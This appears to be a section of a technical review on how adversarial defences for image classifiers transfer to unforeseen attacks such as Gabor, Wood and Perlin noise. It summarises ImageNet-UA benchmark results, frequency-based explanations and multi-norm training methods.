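A defence trained on one kind of attack usually gives only partial protection against other kinds. On ImageNet, adversarial training under the maximum norm raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against Gabor noise optimised for each image only from 0.9% to 1.2%. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, a network with the same kind of training kept 69% accuracy against a similar attack. Most of these tests use noise fitted to each image, which lowers accuracy far more than one fixed texture does.

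### Inside and outside the training limits

If a network is trained at 8/255, its accuracy under any unfamiliar texture of that strength is at least its true robust accuracy at 8/255. This guarantee does not cover a texture at 16/255, which exceeds the training limit. It also does not cover an attack that bends the picture slightly, because shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can change some pixel values by 100 grey levels or more.

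A defence trained on only one family of patterns may fail against other patterns of the same strength. Feature regeneration, for example, was trained on patterns from the 2016 algorithm and recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to some other universal patterns.

### The first edition of ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA is a test suite for noise outside the training limits. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models on a 100-category subset of ImageNet and tested them against eight attacks. Three attacks limit pixel changes by the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm or the sum of all changes. The others warp the picture, alter its JPEG coefficients, or add fog, snow or Gabor noise. For each picture, the attacker adjusts the attack's settings over 200 steps to make the model assign a randomly chosen wrong label.

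Raw accuracy would make a defence look bad on a strong attack and good on a weak one, so Kang and colleagues normalise it. For attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, a model's score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that a ResNet-50 reached after training on that attack. For Gabor noise, $\mathrm{ATA}$ falls from 84.0% at the weakest strength to 14.6% at the strongest and averages 61.5%. A Gabor score of 50 therefore means an average accuracy of about 31%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 4.9, or about 3% accuracy.

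The overall score is an average over six attacks. It excludes maximum-norm and Euclidean attacks because defenders commonly train on those. Euclidean budgets here are measured in grey levels, and a budget of 2,400 is enough to change every pixel value by about 6 levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on maximum-norm attack | Mean score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
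| Maximum norm, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| Maximum norm, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Maximum norm, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| Euclidean, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, 16/255 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Maximum-norm training helped most against other attacks at a budget of 4/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 improved the score on the training attack by 17 points but lowered the mean score on the others by almost 5. At 32/255 the mean was barely higher than at 1/255, and clean accuracy was 15 points lower. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network fits maximum-norm noise too closely at large budgets. A defender who tested only with that noise would miss the drop in the other scores at 16/255.

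Euclidean training generalised better even at similar clean accuracy. It improved the scores on every attack except fog, including Gabor noise and snow. Joint training, which computes both attacks for each picture and learns from the more harmful one, took twice the computation and raised the best mean score by only 0.2.

Joint training can also weaken both defences. A network trained only on warping scored 81 against warping. A network trained on both attacks, with warping at the same strength and maximum-norm noise at 8/255, scored 65 against warping and 35 against the maximum-norm attack.

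### The 2023 edition

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the suite in 2023 under the same title, using all of ImageNet. The new version has eight core attacks and replaces the normalised score with plain average accuracy. Two of the eight add procedural textures. "Gabor" adjusts the values from which a program draws Gabor noise, and "Wood" distorts a pattern of concentric rings. The 11 optional attacks include Fog and one built from layers of Perlin noise.

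| Model | Clean | Gabor | Wood | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, maximum norm, 8/255 | 54.5% | 1.2% | 23.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean | 56.1% | 2.5% | 19.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, maximum norm, 4/255 | 76.8% | 19.5% | 47.2% | 25.8% |
| Swin-base, ordinary | 85.3% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 15.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 29.9% | 39.7% | 27.7% |

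Among the three ResNet-50s, which are the fairest comparison, adversarial training made almost no difference to the Gabor results. It helped much more against Wood, so results for one procedural texture do not predict those for another. Swin-base, a transformer with no defence, did far better on Gabor noise than any ResNet-50. Its design and training differ from theirs in many ways, so the table doesn't show which difference matters.

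Kaufmann and colleagues recommend Euclidean training as the stronger baseline, but its lead in this test comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and maximum-norm training scored 6.9%. Both average about 10% on the other seven attacks.

The results for undefended transformers may be too high because all the attacks behind them use PGD. PGD left DINOv2 with 15.3% accuracy under ordinary pixel changes of 4/255, but stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced that to 0.0%. A better optimiser might lower DINOv2's Gabor score as well.

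In a multiple-choice test, people correctly labelled 93.4% of the pictures attacked with Gabor noise, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones.

### The same textures without optimisation

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested their textures with random settings. This is much closer to universal procedural noise, because nobody fits the pattern to the picture or the model. Accuracy on 1,000 pictures was:

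| Model | Clean | Random Gabor | Random Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.2% | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| ViT-small, ordinary | 78.5% | 66.1% | 70.2% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, ordinary | 82.1% | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Swin-small, maximum norm, 4/255 | 71.1% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 48% accuracy under random Gabor noise but about 1% when the attacker optimised the noise. The optimised result is therefore a poor estimate of how much a fixed texture would reduce accuracy.

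The feature-denoising network lost at most 1.3 points to any procedural texture, but the adversarially trained Swin-small, a newer robust model, lost 13 points to random Gabor noise, slightly more than the undefended ViT-small. The suite limits the values that generate the texture rather than the pixel changes, so its noise may be stronger than 12/255. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every robust model would lose as little as the feature-denoising network.

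Over all eight attacks with random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and the one adversarially trained at 8/255 averaged 40.6%. Much of that gap existed before the attacks. The ordinary network lost 21 points from its clean accuracy and the robust one lost 14, about a quarter of the starting accuracy in both cases. For this ResNet-50, adversarial training did not help much against random disturbances and did not make up for the accuracy it lost on clean pictures.

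### Training on Perlin noise

A defender who expects procedural noise can train on it directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness*, added random Perlin patterns to ImageNet pictures and trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, to classify them. Training from scratch gave accuracy below 60% even on clean pictures. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and adjusting all its layers worked better, reaching 71.0% on clean pictures and 67.6% on noisy ones after two passes through the data.

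Tang and colleagues then attacked the network with Perlin noise. The extra training had raised accuracy under this attack from 34.9% to 59.5%, but accuracy under PGD, which uses optimised noise, was 0.0% both before and after.

Random patterns also worked better for training than patterns chosen by Bayesian optimisation to be harmful, so the method needs little compute. Generating a Perlin pattern took 52 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while computing a one-step gradient attack took 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

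Perlin training can be added to another defence. Tang and colleagues applied it to an Inception v3 already trained with ensemble adversarial training. Accuracy under Perlin noise rose from 20.6% to 73.6%, and accuracy under the two gradient attacks fell by less than one point. Accuracy under PGD was still about 73%. This suggests that the attack was weak or was generated on another network, because ensemble training does not normally stop a white-box attacker.

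Tang and colleagues tested only Perlin noise and gradient attacks, and they leave other procedural noise to future research. Their training patterns also came from a narrow range, with a frequency setting of around 40 and periods of around 2.5 and 60 pixels. A network trained on them might still fail on broad Gabor bands or Worley cells.

### Does resisting fine noise create a weakness to broad noise?

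A defence may fail to transfer because training against fine noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes and shading, which broad noise can disturb. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested this explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) by adding a single wave at a time to each picture. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors with all but the broadest waves. An adversarially trained network made far fewer errors than the ordinary one with fine waves, but more with the very broadest.

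Their tests on common kinds of image damage are less clear once the difference in clean accuracy is taken out. The last two columns here show accuracy lost relative to the same network's clean accuracy:

| Damage | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Loss, ordinary | Loss, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | | |
| Shot noise (fine) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5 points | 4.5 points |
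| Fog (broad) | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3 points | 14.6 points |
| Reduced contrast (broad) | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Brightness (broad) | 94.9% | 87.1% | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |

Yin and colleagues cite the lower scores on fog and contrast as evidence for the explanation. But the adversarially trained network lost less accuracy to reduced contrast than the ordinary network, and almost none to changes in brightness. Among these broad kinds of damage, only fog supports the idea that the training created a new weakness.

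Another experiment used random noise containing only waves that repeat at most once across the picture. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors on it as the adversarially trained one. This is weak evidence of how the adversarially trained network would handle Gabor noise at 16/255 whose bands repeat every 36 pixels. Those bands repeat about six times across a 224-pixel picture, and the noise changes pixel values by at most 16 grey levels, whereas the random noise typically changed them by at least 37.

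The account is incomplete, because matching fog's frequencies in training was not enough to prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on broad random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to individual broad waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can ignore fine detail fairly easily but needs broad detail to recognise objects.

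Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, challenge the account more directly. They restricted PGD attacks to chosen frequencies and tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 the pattern did reverse. Fine attacks did more damage to the ordinary network, and broad attacks did more to the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the whole frequency range. Training on broad attacks protected against broad attacks on every dataset.

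Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks use low and middle frequencies, so PGD training on ImageNet includes noise across a fairly broad range of frequencies from the start. They got the same results after shrinking the ImageNet pictures, which suggests that picture size is not the main cause.

Later papers agree that adversarially trained networks rely more on broad content, but draw different conclusions from it. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) attributes the networks' robustness to this reliance. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that one form of adversarial training made networks more resistant to fine noise on CIFAR-10 but less resistant to broad noise. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) treats the reliance on broad content as a fault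 and proposes a way to correct it.

Liu and colleagues measure the preference by blurring away fine detail and recording the lowest cut-off frequency at which a model still reaches its decision, averaged over many pictures. This shows which information a model uses, but not how the model responds when an attacker adds misleading information at those frequencies.

The account fits ensemble adversarial training best, since the network that Co and colleagues tested was especially vulnerable to wide Gabor bands. Fog was also the only attack in the first ImageNet-UA that Euclidean training did not help against. The account fits PGD training on ImageNet less well, given Maiya and colleagues' results and the feature-denoising network's steady scores. But that network was tested only on narrow Gabor bands, so nobody has shown that it resists wide ones.

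### Training for several attacks at once

Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to improve on training with a single norm. Kaufmann and colleagues combined maximum-norm training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends fractals and other structured images into the training pictures. This raised the mean score on their CIFAR-10 version of the suite from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy by 2 points.

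Kaufmann and colleagues also tested Meta Noise Generation, which trains a second network to produce useful training noise for several norms. It scored 51.1%. They describe this as a rise from 21.4% for the best single-norm model, but their own results include a maximum-norm model that scored 39.8%. The gain over the best single-norm model was 11.3 points, which is still substantial.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. They bound the difference between a model's average losses under two attacks:

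$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\ \le\ \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big)+D .$$

$\Delta_1(x)$ and $\Delta_2(x)$ are the greatest Euclidean distances by which the two attacks can move the model's raw scores for picture $x$, and $n$ is the number of pictures. $M$ reflects how steeply the loss changes with the scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that does well against one will do well against the other. The method therefore penalises large changes in the scores. The defender can compute this penalty only for known attacks, so the bound gives no guarantee against an unseen attack that moves the scores far.

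A cheaper version uses random Gaussian noise to compute the penalty. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one norm and tested them against 12 attacks, including the suite's Gabor noise at medium strength:

| Training | Clean | Gabor | Snow | Small spatial shifts | Worst of 12 for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 91.1% | 66.9% | 24.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Euclidean, with noise penalty | 86.9% | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
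| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 85.5% | 68.9% | 36.8% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Maximum norm, with noise penalty | 80.7% | 68.3% | 35.8% | 34.6% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10, resistance transferred well to Gabor noise even without the penalty, unlike in the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet. The two results do not conflict, because CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and the networks and noise settings may also differ. The penalty helped against Gabor noise after Euclidean training but not after maximum-norm training. No model came close to resisting all 12 attacks.

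Training a network on a new attack can weaken its protection against earlier ones. When a network trained on Euclidean attacks was fine-tuned on spatial shifts alone, its accuracy against Euclidean attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With a penalty computed from the attack, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The penalty is not always worth using, though. Dai and colleagues trained a network against four attacks in turn, and the version with the penalty reached 34.9% accuracy against the worst of the four. Fine-tuning without the penalty, using the most harmful known attack for each picture, reached 36.0%. Both took about 27 hours in total. Training on all four from the start took 61 hours and reached 37.4%.

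Choosing one attack at random for each batch saves most of that time. In the same experiments, this approach took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also samples one norm per batch and applies the method to full ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10.

Researchers use the word "union" for different measures of robustness to several norms, so scores with that name may not be comparable. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, counts a picture only if the model resists attacks under all three norms tested. The method achieved the best published result on CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets. *Generalist++* (2025) instead averages accuracy under two norms. A model with 70% accuracy under one norm and 30% under the other would score 50% by this average but at most 30% by the measure in *S2O*, which can't exceed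 accuracy under the weakest norm.

Purifying the image may transfer better than adversarial training when the attack's norm changes. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that purifiers worked against several norms, while adversarially trained models mainly resisted the kind they had trained on. Within a single norm and budget, adversarially trained models were more robust to a change of attack. Transfer across norms is plausible for diffusion purifiers, which train without any attacks. But a purifier that handles several norms may still leave broad bands of noise in the image, since changing the norm does not necessarily make the noise broader.
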